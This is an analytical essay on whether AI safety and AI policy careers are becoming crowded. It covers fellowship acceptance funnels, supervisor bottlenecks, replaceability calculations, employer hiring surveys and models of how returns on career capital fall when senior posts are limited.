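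Past results look much better than one in ten. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety, and data on several other programmes suggest a similar figure. But if 80% of 2,000 fellows found work in the field in a single year, that would be 1,600 people, more than the 1,104 in McAleese's entire count. Unless the field more than doubles, either the rate will fall or the 2,000 include many people counted more than once. Some people certainly are. In a dataset of just over 600 alumni, Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, a remote mentoring programme, and another 13 who had moved between the governance fellowships at GovAI and ERA. Zurek doubts that the 80% rate holds across all programmes, particularly short or remote ones.

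Acceptance rates exaggerate the competition for a similar reason, because they count applications and one person can send many. Suppose 5,000 people each apply to eight programmes, which have 2,000 places between them. The programmes accept only 5% of the 40,000 applications, but 40% of the people get in.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows in more detail where one programme turned people away in summer 2026:

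| Stage | Applicants remaining |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 |
| Reached the stage of applying to particular mentors | 804 |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

MATS waitlisted the 63 people who were ranked but not offered a place. If they were the only other applicants who could have made good use of one, the programme was about two thirds of the size it should have been. But the largest cut came earlier, when MATS used scores from a language model to drop 1,187 people so that the pool was small enough for mentors to review. Some mentors might have wanted a few of those people. A shortage of experienced researchers' time therefore limits both how many applications get a careful reading and how many juniors get a supervisor.

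Zurek thinks the field loses many promising candidates more or less at random, because reviewers have little time for each application and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. She also found that many fellowships took fewer people than they had room for. Programmes that leave places empty while rejecting hundreds of applicants evidently think the next-best applicant would not be worth admitting. They could test this by admitting a few applicants from just below the cutoff and following their careers.

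### What raises the limit

The number of places is not fixed. In the illustration, several changes would increase it:

| Change | New places a year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 50 more people become supervisors | 250 |
| Each senior supervises three juniors instead of two | 300 |
| Juniors need supervision for one year instead of two | 400 |

These figures apply once each change has taken full effect, and they assume there is money and useful work for the juniors after their training.

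The extra 50 supervisors could be a quarter of the juniors who finish in one year, or experienced researchers from other fields. Seniors could take on a third junior if someone else did part of the supervision. In the winter of 2022–23, MATS added support staff to do this, helping fellows plan their research and get past obstacles. Zurek reports that research managers, who do similar work in permanent jobs, are particularly hard to find. They don't need to be great researchers, so she suggests that some people who plan to do research would achieve more by managing it.

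Better preparation could shorten the period of supervision. Teichman's interviewees wanted fellows to practise on large shared codebases like those at AI companies, and to leave with a standard written evaluation from their mentor. Some wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates, but others found even three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Evaluations and trials make it easier to choose people, but juniors hired this way still need a supervisor.

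Training places have been easier to add than jobs. For MATS's winter 2024–25 programme, 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take only about 80. Guiding a fellow for a few months on someone else's funding is a much smaller commitment for a senior researcher than employing a junior for years, so mentors can be plentiful while employers remain short of supervisors. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that summer's cohort, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, as its largest so far. MATS then added an autumn cohort as it moved to three programmes a year. On its own, this would lengthen the queue for permanent posts. A new track for people who want to found organisations or build the field could help shorten it, because founders create jobs.

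Founders and managers need other staff. Kairos and Constellation counted about 20 fellowships for researchers and seven for everyone else. They said that advertisements for research posts drew dozens of qualified applicants, while a post for a programme manager or other generalist might attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who met the core requirements. They drew on their own hiring, accounts from organisations they know and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. An unfilled generalist post can limit hiring for other posts, since a good head of operations may let an organisation hire several more researchers.

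How scarce such people are depends on what employers require. Kairos and Constellation think an outsider can do finance or legal work well, but that a programme manager needs real commitment to the mission and enough knowledge of AI safety to recognise a good opportunity. One of Zurek's readers replied that environmental, labour and health movements employ tens of thousands of experienced organisers, and that the field may be looking in the wrong places. Some managers in AI safety believe a capable outsider can learn enough about AI safety in weeks. If they are right, this part of the shortage could ease quickly, because people who have run organisations elsewhere already have the experience that takes far longer to gain.

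Grantmakers can be a bottleneck too. Zurek reports that Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, while Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. She suspects that growing any faster would lower the quality of their decisions, though no foundation has confirmed this. If she is right, a sudden increase in donations to AI safety would take time to turn into jobs.

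Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, argues that many of the people the larger technical and policy organisations are about to hire would do more good by starting or joining projects that bring others into the field. She reasons that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own impact. Bergal makes grants for such work at Coefficient Giving, where her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. When she asked Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, about her claim, he said that anyone capable of this work should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know how many of the new hires were capable of it.

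The doubling also depends on what happens to the friend. If she competes with 2,000 other people for the 200 places in the illustration, the gain is much smaller. If she becomes a research manager and enables ten seniors to supervise one more junior each, she makes room for ten people. "Capacity building" covers both cases, so a donor or a graduate has to ask whether a particular project adds applicants or places.

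### Government posts

Much less is known about hiring in AI policy. Zurek found "close to zero" public information on what policy and governance organisations need, and the fullest account she could find was from 2023. Teichman interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work. Zurek found about 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance, and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. At least a few of these fellowships had left places empty despite plenty of applications.

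More supervisors would not remove some of the main limits. Most AI policy jobs in the United States require living in Washington, or at least spending a lot of time there, and work on European Union policy usually means moving to Brussels. Besides citizenship, public institutions may require a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. A donor can fund another post at a think tank, but governments decide how many officials they employ.

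The best-known policy fellowships are small. According to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was placing 35 more in 2026, its largest cohort. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the next round, which offers up to two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a Washington think tank. TechCongress, a similar programme, placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. The two 2026 cohorts total 50 people, fewer than half as many as MATS took in one summer, and both programmes also cover technologies other than AI.

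Congress has 535 voting members. If each employed one AI adviser who stayed for three years, about 180 of these posts would open each year, however many people the field had trained. The real number is surely lower for now, since many members will not want a specialist. Committees, federal agencies, state governments and think tanks would add other openings.

Training people for policy work also takes up places in government. Teichman's interviewees said many technically strong candidates did not understand which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and that much of this knowledge comes only from working in government. They thought fellows learned far more in a congressional office or an agency than from an independent policy project.

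If our graduate is a US citizen and willing to live in Washington, these requirements exclude some of her competitors, but policy is still hard to enter. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 3.8% of the people who chose its policy and strategy track (17 of 445) and 6.4% of those who chose experimental technical research (107 of 1,683). Applicants could choose more than one track, so the groups overlap.

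Government capacity can also grow suddenly when an agency sets up an AI office. Dozens of posts may open within months, and the agency will fill them with people who already have the required citizenship and security clearance and some idea of how government works. Flynn's reason for preparing in advance still applies to such jobs, even though the questions that held the field back in 2017 are clearer now.

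### Can the field grow too fast?

In 2023 MATS responded to critics who thought some programmes were enlarging the field too quickly. The critics said these programmes produced more would-be researchers than there were jobs, and that some of the people they encouraged went on to make AI more powerful. They also worried that newcomers who were naive or too deferential would lower the quality of the field's thinking. MATS accepted that these concerns were real and important. It said slower, more careful work would be wiser if advanced AI were a long way off, but its managers did not expect to have that much time.

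The faster a field grows, the larger the share of its people who are new. McAleese estimates that technical safety grows by 21% a year. At that rate, if nobody leaves, about one person in six is new at the end of the year. If a field doubles in a year, half its people are new, and if it triples, two thirds are. A field with that many newcomers has relatively few experienced people to notice when a popular line of research is unproductive.

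Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, thinks funders have worried too much about diluting the field. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he recalls an influential 2022 memo that opposed building a mass movement for that reason, and says that grantmakers sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. The leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. This shows that an organisation can absorb newcomers very quickly and still produce a great deal. However, a company soon learns whether customers like its product, while safety researchers may wait years to find out whether a method works on systems that do not exist yet, so poor work can spread further in the meantime.

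Kairos and Constellation favour growth, but they also believe that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially those outside the top 10%. This is a reason to train other kinds of people as well, but it doesn't imply that the weaker researchers do harm.

Bergal takes the possibility of harm more seriously. People who recruit for the field can misrepresent its ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to someone who misuses it. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud, among the substantial harms from groups concerned with global catastrophic risks. Her best guess is that the good has far outweighed the bad, but this is a personal judgement by someone whose job is to fund such work. She suggests that sceptics assess each project separately, which seems sensible because a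 workshop for a dozen engineers carries different risks from a video for millions.

Newcomers' mistakes in policy can be hard to undo. Flynn argued in 2017 that it is difficult to pass a law that does the opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and that an arms race is easier to start than to stop. He wanted people to hold back on most questions until the overall strategy was clear. One reader replied that it might never become clear enough, and that delay also does damage because people with less concern for the public would get their preferred policies adopted first and gain the reputation and contacts that bring influence later.

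The reader's argument is stronger now that governments are making decisions about advanced AI whether or not anyone advises them to wait. When the White House delayed the release of GPT-5.6, people who stayed silent until they were certain would have had no say in how the delay was handled. Flynn's concern is still a good reason for an experienced colleague to check what a newcomer proposes to a legislator, although this takes up more of experienced colleagues' already scarce time.

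## What would happen if you did not take the job

A supervisor with room for one junior researcher this year will take one, whoever applies. If our graduate gets the place, technical safety might have gained a researcher without her. The formula k/N gives the value of a recruit who makes the field one person larger. Whether she does so depends on her replaceability, which is how much of her work someone else would otherwise have done.

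Neglectedness and replaceability can favour different choices, because neglectedness describes a whole field and replaceability concerns one person in one post. In the earlier example with a k of 100, one more person adds 0.5 units to a field of 200 people and 0.1 to a field of 1,000. Suppose the smaller field has a single vacancy, and an equally good candidate will take it if our graduate declines but leave the field if she accepts. She then adds nothing by accepting. If the larger field has a vacancy that nobody else can fill, she adds 0.1 units by taking it, so the larger field is the better choice.

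### What each candidate would do otherwise

Suppose a think tank offers our graduate an AI policy job in which she would do 100 units of good a year. She would do 60 in technical safety. The runner-up, who has a law degree, would do 80 in the policy job and 30 in any other job open to him.

Someone who ignores replaceability would credit her with all 100 units. A simple correction subtracts the runner-up's 80 and leaves 20. Neither figure takes account of what the two candidates would do elsewhere, which the full comparison includes:

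| What happens | Her work | His work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the post | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| She declines and he takes it | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| She declines and it stays empty | 60 | 30 | 90 |

If he would take the post, her acceptance lowers the total by 10, even though she is better at the job. If the post would otherwise stay empty, her acceptance raises the total by 40. She will rarely know which of these would happen. If p is the chance that the post would stay empty, accepting changes the expected total by

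50p − 10

On these figures, she should accept if that chance is more than one in five.

His other options matter just as much. If he could do 80 units in another job instead of 30, the total would be 180 with her in the post and 140 with him in it. She would add 40 by taking the post, the same as if it would otherwise have stayed empty.

The runner-up may take another job and displace someone else, who then has to look elsewhere. This chain ends when someone fills a job that would have stayed empty or when someone leaves the field. If the number of posts is fixed, a new graduate's arrival eventually pushes somebody out, but if employers have more posts than suitable candidates, the field grows by one person. Junior technical posts are probably closer to the fixed case at the moment, because supervisors are scarce and employers are selective.

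### From doctors to ripple effects

The economist Robin Hanson recalls in *Docs Not So Helpful* that he made a version of this argument in 2006. He wrote that doctors provide services of great value, but someone who chooses to become one "cannot take full credit for this value".

Gregory Lewis, who applied to medical school at 17 because he wanted to help people (Lewis, 2015, *How many lives does a doctor save?*), tried to estimate how many lives a doctor saves. His calculation in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* divides medicine's contribution to health in the UK by the number of doctors, which gives about 70 lives saved per career. He warned that this average is a poor guide to what a new doctor would add. According to *Thinking more on a doctor's value*, his original 2012 estimate of the difference a doctor can make was around 20 lives, excluding donations. The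 70 comes from a later version of the series, so the two figures can only be compared roughly.

An estimate of the lives saved by one more doctor applies in full only if a newcomer raises the number of working doctors by one. When more people become doctors, hospitals probably employ more of them, but by less than one for each newcomer. If each newcomer added half a doctor on average, an estimate of 20 lives saved would fall to 10, before adjusting for any difference in skill between the newcomer and the person displaced.

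In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes oversimplified the argument. It suggested that readers could simply compare themselves with whoever would otherwise take the job, and that the good they did directly was typically close to zero. It used this to support earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Someone else in the same job probably wouldn't give away 30% of the salary, so the donations are much harder to replace than the work.

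80,000 Hours withdrew the simple version of the replaceability argument in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). An employer that loses its first choice may find nobody suitable at the same salary. The first choice may also be much better than the second, and a displaced candidate can do good somewhere else. Replaceability does make a person's true impact smaller than it looks, but half of a very large impact is still large.

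80,000 Hours had also used the argument that someone else would take the job as a partial defence of harmful work, but later pointed out that half of a very large harm is still a large harm. Most moral theories that judge acts by more than their consequences also forbid harming people even if they would have suffered the harm anyway. An engineer who speeds up the development of dangerous AI therefore can't excuse the work just by saying that a colleague would have done it.

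80,000 Hours ended the article with an apology. It feared that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own, and that it had waited too long to correct a misunderstanding it knew about. It also maintained that replaceability had never played a big part in its online career guide.

Some people in the same circles then went to the other extreme and credited each recruit with the full value of the job, reasoning that the displaced candidate would do just as much good elsewhere. In the example, this holds only if the law graduate finds other work worth 80 units. Even then, our graduate has to subtract the 60 units she gives up in technical safety.

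The displaced candidate may also care about different things, as *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out. Suppose the law graduate would return to commercial law, which our graduate values at zero. By her standards, the total is then 100 if she takes the post and 140 if he does, so her accepting lowers the total by 40 units instead of 10.

She can also be harder to replace if the next candidate has different aims. Suppose a government agency's second choice has little interest in catastrophic risks and would do only 20 units of good in the post, by her standards, and none elsewhere. The total is 100 if she accepts and 80 if she declines. Such second choices may be common in government, while finalists for a job at an AI safety nonprofit are more likely to share her concerns. If so, a government post could be worth more to her than she would guess from the number of applicants,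 though nobody seems to have measured how often the second choice has different aims.

### Comparative advantage among people who share aims

When candidates do share aims, they can ask which arrangement of people and jobs does the most good. The person with a comparative advantage in a job is the one whose output it raises most relative to their alternatives, and this may not be the best performer. Our graduate would produce 100 in the policy post and 60 elsewhere, while the law graduate would produce 80 and 30. She would outperform him in either role, but the policy post raises her output by 40 and his by 50, so he should have it.

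80,000 Hours thought comparative advantage was a better argument for earning to give than replaceability. People who are unusually good at earning money can specialise in that and leave direct work to others. By the same reasoning, a mathematician with rare research ability might leave a policy post to a lawyer who would be slightly worse at it.

The numbers are hard to find out. The think tank can compare the two candidates' likely work in the post, but it has little reason to find out what either would do elsewhere. Our graduate knows her own options but may never learn who came second. She could still follow 80,000 Hours' recommendation and ask the think tank what it would do if it couldn't hire her.

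### How much employers prefer their first choice

Some evidence on the gap between candidates comes from leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use limited resources to do the most good. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* reports how much these leaders thought a typical hire was worth to their organisations:

| Average value to the organisation | Junior hire | Senior hire |
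|---|---|---|
| First choice over second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Making a hire over leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

If "making a hire" means getting the first choice, the second choice is worth 67% as much in a junior post and 69% in a senior one. In our example, the runner-up would do 67 to 69 units in the post instead of 80. The total would be 130 if our graduate took the job and 127 to 129 if the runner-up did, so the choice would be nearly even.

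These figures have several weaknesses. The respondents worked on many causes besides AI safety, and may not have been representative of leaders in the movement. There were also few of them; judging by the total and the average, only eleven answered a separate question about funding. The questions were hypothetical, and an organisation with plenty of money can name a large sum without thinking its first choice is far better than its second. The answers also measure value to the employer, so they leave out what the candidates would do elsewhere.

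People with hiring experience disagree about how much better an employer's first choice is than its second. One recruiter with more than six years in such organisations could not recall a round in which the top two candidates were indistinguishable. In one current round, the recruiter's colleagues guessed that the first choice might have twice the impact of the second. In others, the gap was so large that they hired nobody and the work was not done. A sceptic replied that, if the survey figures were right, an employer should be about equally happy with its first choice working roughly two thirds of the time or its second choice working full time for the same salary. He found this hard to believe for junior posts.

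Earlier surveys produced even larger sums. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* reports that in 2017 and 2018 the median leader would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet the same organisations hired slowly and turned away people who seemed qualified.

This is partly because the surveys asked how much money would compensate the employer if a recent hire could not work for it, or for anyone else, for three years. The employer has already chosen and trained that person, so the answers tell us little about a typical applicant. 80,000 Hours later agreed that the results had misled many readers.

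No comparable figures seem to exist for AI safety organisations alone. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run leading organisations in the field about whom they planned to hire and which qualities were hardest to find (*Survey results*, 2025). When asked how newcomers should build their skills, they mentioned BlueDot's courses most often. These answers help a candidate prepare, but she would still need to know how much better she would be at the job than the next-best applicant.

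### What MATS learned from its alumni

A fellowship faces a similar problem when it measures its own effect, because its fellows might have found work in the field anyway. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. By mid-2024, 72 (46%) had replied. Of these, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. On a separate question, 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The most common kind of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong.

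The 78% is hard to interpret because it combines "probably" with "possibly", which is a weak word. By coincidence, 78% of respondents also said they were working on AI alignment or control, either for an employer or independently. Because the response rate was low, the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the alumni who did not respond were doing this work, to 90%, if all of them were.

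About 30% of the alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argues that these motivated people were the most likely to enter the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people instead of how much it helps them. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. That assessment estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

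Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above a programme's cutoff with those just below it. If the two groups were about equally able when they applied, a difference in how many work full time on AI safety eighteen months later would show the programme's effect. Most cohorts are too small for this, so she would combine data from several programmes.

Critics of the proposal said that one person in a cohort of sixty might account for half of the cohort's impact, and that comparing applicants near the cutoff would miss that person. A defender of the proposal replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points could be true, since a programme might help one of its best fellows a great deal and most of the others very little.

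Ryan Kidd of MATS responded that MATS's main goal is to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. He also quoted Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If Hobbhahn is right, MATS helped create posts that nobody would otherwise have filled, as well as helping people win existing ones.

A comparison at the cutoff would still not show whether employers could have hired equally good people instead. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the successful candidate.

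In a later survey, from 2025, MATS alumni named the ways the programme had helped them: 32 chose increased skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Greater skill improves a person's work. A better résumé or reference may only change who gets a job, though it can also help an employer recognise the better candidate.

### When personal fit outweighs the field

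Suppose the average technical researcher does 1 unit of good and the average policy worker does 2, and our graduate would be average in policy but among the best in research. If the best researchers do only 1.2 times as much good as the average researcher, she should choose policy, where she would do 2 units instead of 1.2. If they do five times as much, she should choose research, where she would do 5 units instead of 2. The advice to enter the field with the higher average therefore holds only when people's performance varies little or when nobody can tell in advance who will do well. Good fit usually also makes her harder to replace, because the runner-up is less likely to match her.

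Fit is hard to predict. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared applications with mentors' later ratings for three cohorts of fellows. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. According to MATS (2026), scores on a coding test helped predict who was admitted but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings.

These results cover only people whom MATS admitted. An application can help separate strong candidates from weak ones but be of little use for ranking the strong ones, so the weak correlations don't show that selection is useless. The ratings are also imperfect, since mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks on everything.

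Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average barely changed, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher had first rated one of the two strongest performers "below average".

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* adds that people often judge themselves even less accurately, and that someone who does poorly in one role may do well in a similar-looking one. Our graduate would learn more from a short research project and a few weeks of policy work than from guessing which suits her. She should change her plans very little after one rejection from either field.

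### What hundreds of applicants show

Many people assume that if hundreds have applied for a post, another applicant can add nothing. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explains that this depends on how ability is distributed. Suppose applicants are a random sample of some larger population, and the employer always picks the best one. The table compares the runner-up's expected output with the winner's under three assumptions:

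| Distribution of ability | 10 applicants | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between zero and a maximum | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Exponential (high ability becomes steadily rarer) | 66% | 81% | 87% |
| Pareto with an exponent of 2 (a few people far above the rest) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If ability is evenly spread and a hundred people apply, the runner-up would do almost as much as the person hired. If ability follows the Pareto distribution, the runner-up would do half as much, however many people apply. The 2024 survey implies a figure between these extremes, with the runner-up doing 67–69% as much.

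Employers can't always pick the best applicant, which narrows the expected gap in performance between the person they hire and the runner-up. If applications explain a quarter of the variation in performance, the correlation between the two is 0.5. A candidate whose application is one standard deviation better than the runner-up's would then be expected to perform only half a standard deviation better in the job.

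Fewer people could also replace you than the number of applicants suggests. Fewer than a quarter of the people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 were invited to a work test or interview. A commenter who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, said a programme with room for 25 people might find only 15 good enough among 100 applicants and run with 15; another good applicant could then join without displacing anyone.

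A large pool of applicants is therefore a weak reason not to apply. If our graduate isn't the best candidate, the employer will probably choose someone else, and she will have lost only the time she spent applying. If she gets an offer, she can ask what the employer would do if she declined. If it would have to restart the search, the post is much like the empty one in the example. If it would hire an equally good runner-up, her decision should depend more on what she and the runner-up would each do elsewhere.

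## Whether career capital pays off when many people build it

If our graduate is not yet the best candidate for a post, she can spend a few years becoming a better one by building career capital, which is anything she gains that makes her more useful later. In *Our new series on building skills* (2024), 80,000 Hours divided career capital into skills, connections, credentials, character and runway (how long she could live on her savings). It advised young people to prioritise it in most cases, because some jobs do far more good than others and career capital is one of the main ways to get the best ones.

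This reasoning is good for one reader, but whether it holds for 2,000 depends on why the best jobs do so much good. 80,000 Hours once divided the discretionary federal budget by the number of people at each level of the US government. This came to about $700,000 a year per federal employee and $425 million per political appointee, a ratio of about 600. These are very rough upper limits, because the same dollar counts towards several people. But where influence comes with an office, training more people does not create more influence. For example, there are about 4,000 political appointments, however many people prepare for them. Research has no such fixed number of top places, and one researcher finding a good way to detect deception in AI systems does not stop others from finding more.

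### Skills, credentials and contacts

Suppose 100 people want ten policy jobs, and all of them learn to draft legislation. The ten who get the jobs will write better laws. Each additional drafter may add less than the one before, but the skill remains just as useful.

Suppose all 100 people take a two-year degree that teaches them nothing and only shows employers who is most able. If only ten had taken it, those ten might have got the jobs. When everyone takes it, employers still hire the people who already ranked highest, and the group has lost 200 person-years.

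Degrees both teach students and rank them for employers. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter from May 2026, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's finding that the last year of college raises American earnings by roughly 30%, while each of the first three adds about 6%. Students surely do not learn five times as much in the last year, so employers seem to be paying partly for the certificate. Researchers still disagree about how much of a degree's effect on earnings comes from what students learn.

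Career capital that only improves an applicant's ranking, without making them better at the job, can still do some good if it helps someone who cares about catastrophic risks get a job over someone who doesn't. This is more likely in government than in a technical safety organisation. The benefit shrinks as more people with the same concerns apply, because they start to displace one another.

The value of a credential also depends on who is hiring. Under President Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in President Trump's first term, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*. A security clearance, unlike a degree, is a permission as well as a signal. Getting one can take more than a year, so someone who already has one can start sooner.

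Contacts can become more valuable as a field grows. If our graduate trains with 30 people and a tenth of them reach senior posts, she will know three senior officials even if she never becomes one. *Your goal isn't really to get a job* describes Washington as running on personal trust, where it matters to be known to a small group who can vouch for you. But a busy official can trust and listen to only so many advisers, so his attention becomes harder to get as more people seek it.

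*The career and the community*, a 2019 essay addressed to effective altruists, argues that once you know someone who knows almost everyone in the movement, meeting more of its members helps you much less. A contact outside the movement also helps everyone inside it reach more people. Jason Matheny, for example, had worked in national security, intelligence and technology policy before he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and he brought contacts that AI safety researchers could not have gained by introducing one another. As more people enter the field, our graduate would therefore add more by getting to know procurement officials or committee lawyers than by attending another AI safety conference.

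Crowding barely reduces the value of good character, since one person's honesty doesn't make another's less useful. Savings become more useful when jobs are scarce, because they let a candidate wait for the right opening or work unpaid on a project that demonstrates her ability.

### Room for about 200 people

80,000 Hours estimated that US AI policy could use about 200 entrants. It assumed that at least 20 senior offices need someone who understands advanced AI, and that a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior role. It added that this kind of estimate ignores what the same people could do elsewhere, but it still believed that diminishing returns were far from making policy a poor choice for the next person.

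80,000 Hours published the article behind the estimate in 2019 and revised it in July 2023. It said in the announcement that the article drew on conversations with three senior officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and various outside experts. The 10% is an assumption, although these people could describe how careers in government work. Elsewhere, the article uses a very simple model to estimate that an average federal employee in Washington can expect to spend 6% of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the level just below political appointees. 80,000 Hours guessed that its readers' chance of promotion to that level was higher. If the chance of reaching a useful senior post were 6%, filling 20 of them would take about 330 people.

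The estimate implies that most entrants will never hold one of these posts. 80,000 Hours accepts this and calls the path high-risk and high-reward. It expects the median person working on AI policy to have little effect, but recommends the work because a few people might have a very large effect.

The field has grown since then. If Zurek's guess is right, several hundred people now finish policy and governance fellowships each year. Many of them work outside the United States or on other technologies. Nobody has counted how many people are aiming at senior American posts, but that number could well be near or above 200 by now.

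The November 2025 guide does not repeat the estimate. 80,000 Hours now says the field is still small, demand for capable people is growing rapidly, and new institutions keep appearing. It advises people early in a policy career to put career capital first, even in jobs unrelated to AI. For example, an intern in Congress will spend much of her time answering phones, but she will learn how Congress works and meet people who can help her later. 80,000 Hours also recommends keeping options open, because nobody knows which offices will matter in five years.

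The guide recommends faster routes for readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years. These include a short master's degree instead of a law degree or doctorate, a fellowship like Horizon's, or a job in a congressional office. Congressional offices require few formal credentials, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. 80,000 Hours thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy.

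### A model with twenty posts

Returns could fall suddenly as more people build career capital. Suppose that only 20 posts matter, that each entrant independently has a 10% chance of becoming good enough for one, and that an entrant helps only by filling a post that would otherwise go to someone who does not understand advanced AI. In this simple model, each person who qualifies helps until all 20 posts are filled, and anyone who qualifies after that adds nothing.

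| Entrants so far | Posts they fill, on average | Each entrant's chance of getting a post | Posts filled by adding one more entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 200 | 18.3 | 9.2% | 0.047 |
| 300 | 20.0 | 6.7% | 0.002 |

The 200th entrant still adds something, because chance sometimes leaves fewer than 20 qualified people, but she adds only about half as much as the average entrant before her. Entrants 201 to 300 together fill fewer than two more posts.

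The table also shows why people in a crowded field may not notice the crowding. When the number of entrants rises from 100 to 300, each person's chance of getting a post falls by a third, but what the next person adds falls by 98%. Someone who tracked how many alumni of a policy fellowship reached senior posts would see only a modest decline.

### More posts, better candidates and work below the top

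The steep fall depends on there being exactly 20 posts, but 80,000 Hours wrote "at least" 20. The same article lists 16 congressional committees and about 20 executive branch offices that are likely to matter. If there are 40 posts, the next person after 300 entrants would add 0.096 filled posts instead of 0.002, and the sharp decline would come at around 400 entrants.

State governments offer more opportunities outside Washington, D.C. 80,000 Hours says that state jobs are less competitive than federal ones and that the field is less saturated, and it names California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington state as the most promising. State staffs are small, so one capable person may have unusual influence. However, Congress can override state laws, and contacts in Sacramento may be of little use in Washington, D.C.

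Party politics also limits how many qualified people a government can use at once. Suppose only supporters of the party in power can hold the 20 posts, the 300 entrants divide evenly between two parties, and each party governs half the time. Only 150 entrants are eligible at any moment. One more entrant adds 0.089 posts while her party governs. Her average over time is about 0.044, more than twenty times the figure without parties.

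If 250 of the 300 supported one party and 50 the other, the next person would add about 0.006 on the larger side and 0.05 on the smaller. Our graduate's political views could then matter more than the size of the field, though she would have to hold them sincerely. This applies mainly to political appointees and congressional staff, since civil servants keep their jobs when the party in power changes.

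A larger pool also lets employers choose better people. With 300 entrants, about 30 qualify for the 20 posts. Suppose their output varies with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. An employer who could identify the best 20 would get people about 11% better than average, which over 20 posts is worth as much as filling two more. That is at least as much as the third hundred entrants add by filling empty posts. But employers cannot see performance in advance. If their judgements have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, as in the earlier example of hiring rounds, the gain is half as large.

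People can also do good work without reaching the top. Suppose that filling a senior post is worth 100 units and that every entrant does 2 units of useful work in more junior jobs. One more entrant adds 12 units after the first 100 and about 2.2 after the first 300, a fall of about four fifths, compared with 98% if junior work is ignored. The result depends heavily on the figure for junior work, which nobody has measured. Some evidence suggests that people below the top do matter. Elected officials have to cover every subject and rely on specialists, and most of the mid-level and senior federal employees whom 80,000 Hours interviewed could describe a large effect they had had. They said they had more often stopped an accidentally harmful policy than made something good happen. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and people tend to remember their successes.

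Someone who finds AI policy too crowded can take her skills to another field. 80,000 Hours suggests that a person with experience in national security could work on preventing engineered pandemics or a war between great powers. This option makes the 201st entrant's decision less risky than the model implies. In the same article, 80,000 Hours warns that some of what people learn in government does not transfer to other jobs, and that serving one administration as a political appointee can shut someone out of the next.

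Together, these corrections make a sudden limit at 200 unlikely, but they depend on other people not planning the same career moves. Someone who chooses AI policy because she could later move to pandemic policy is relying on that field having room when hundreds of her colleagues try to move there too.

### When two years of study pay for themselves

Career capital takes time to build, and the field grows while she builds it. Suppose our graduate can do a year's work now, or study for t years first and do it afterwards. Study multiplies her output by q. The field grows at a yearly rate g, and each year there is a chance h that the work comes too late to matter. With logarithmic returns, a unit of work is worth k/N, so its value falls as N grows. After t years, the field is (1 + g)ᵗ times as large, and the chance that her work is still in time is (1 − h)ᵗ. Waiting therefore pays only if

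q > ((1 + g) ÷ (1 − h))ᵗ

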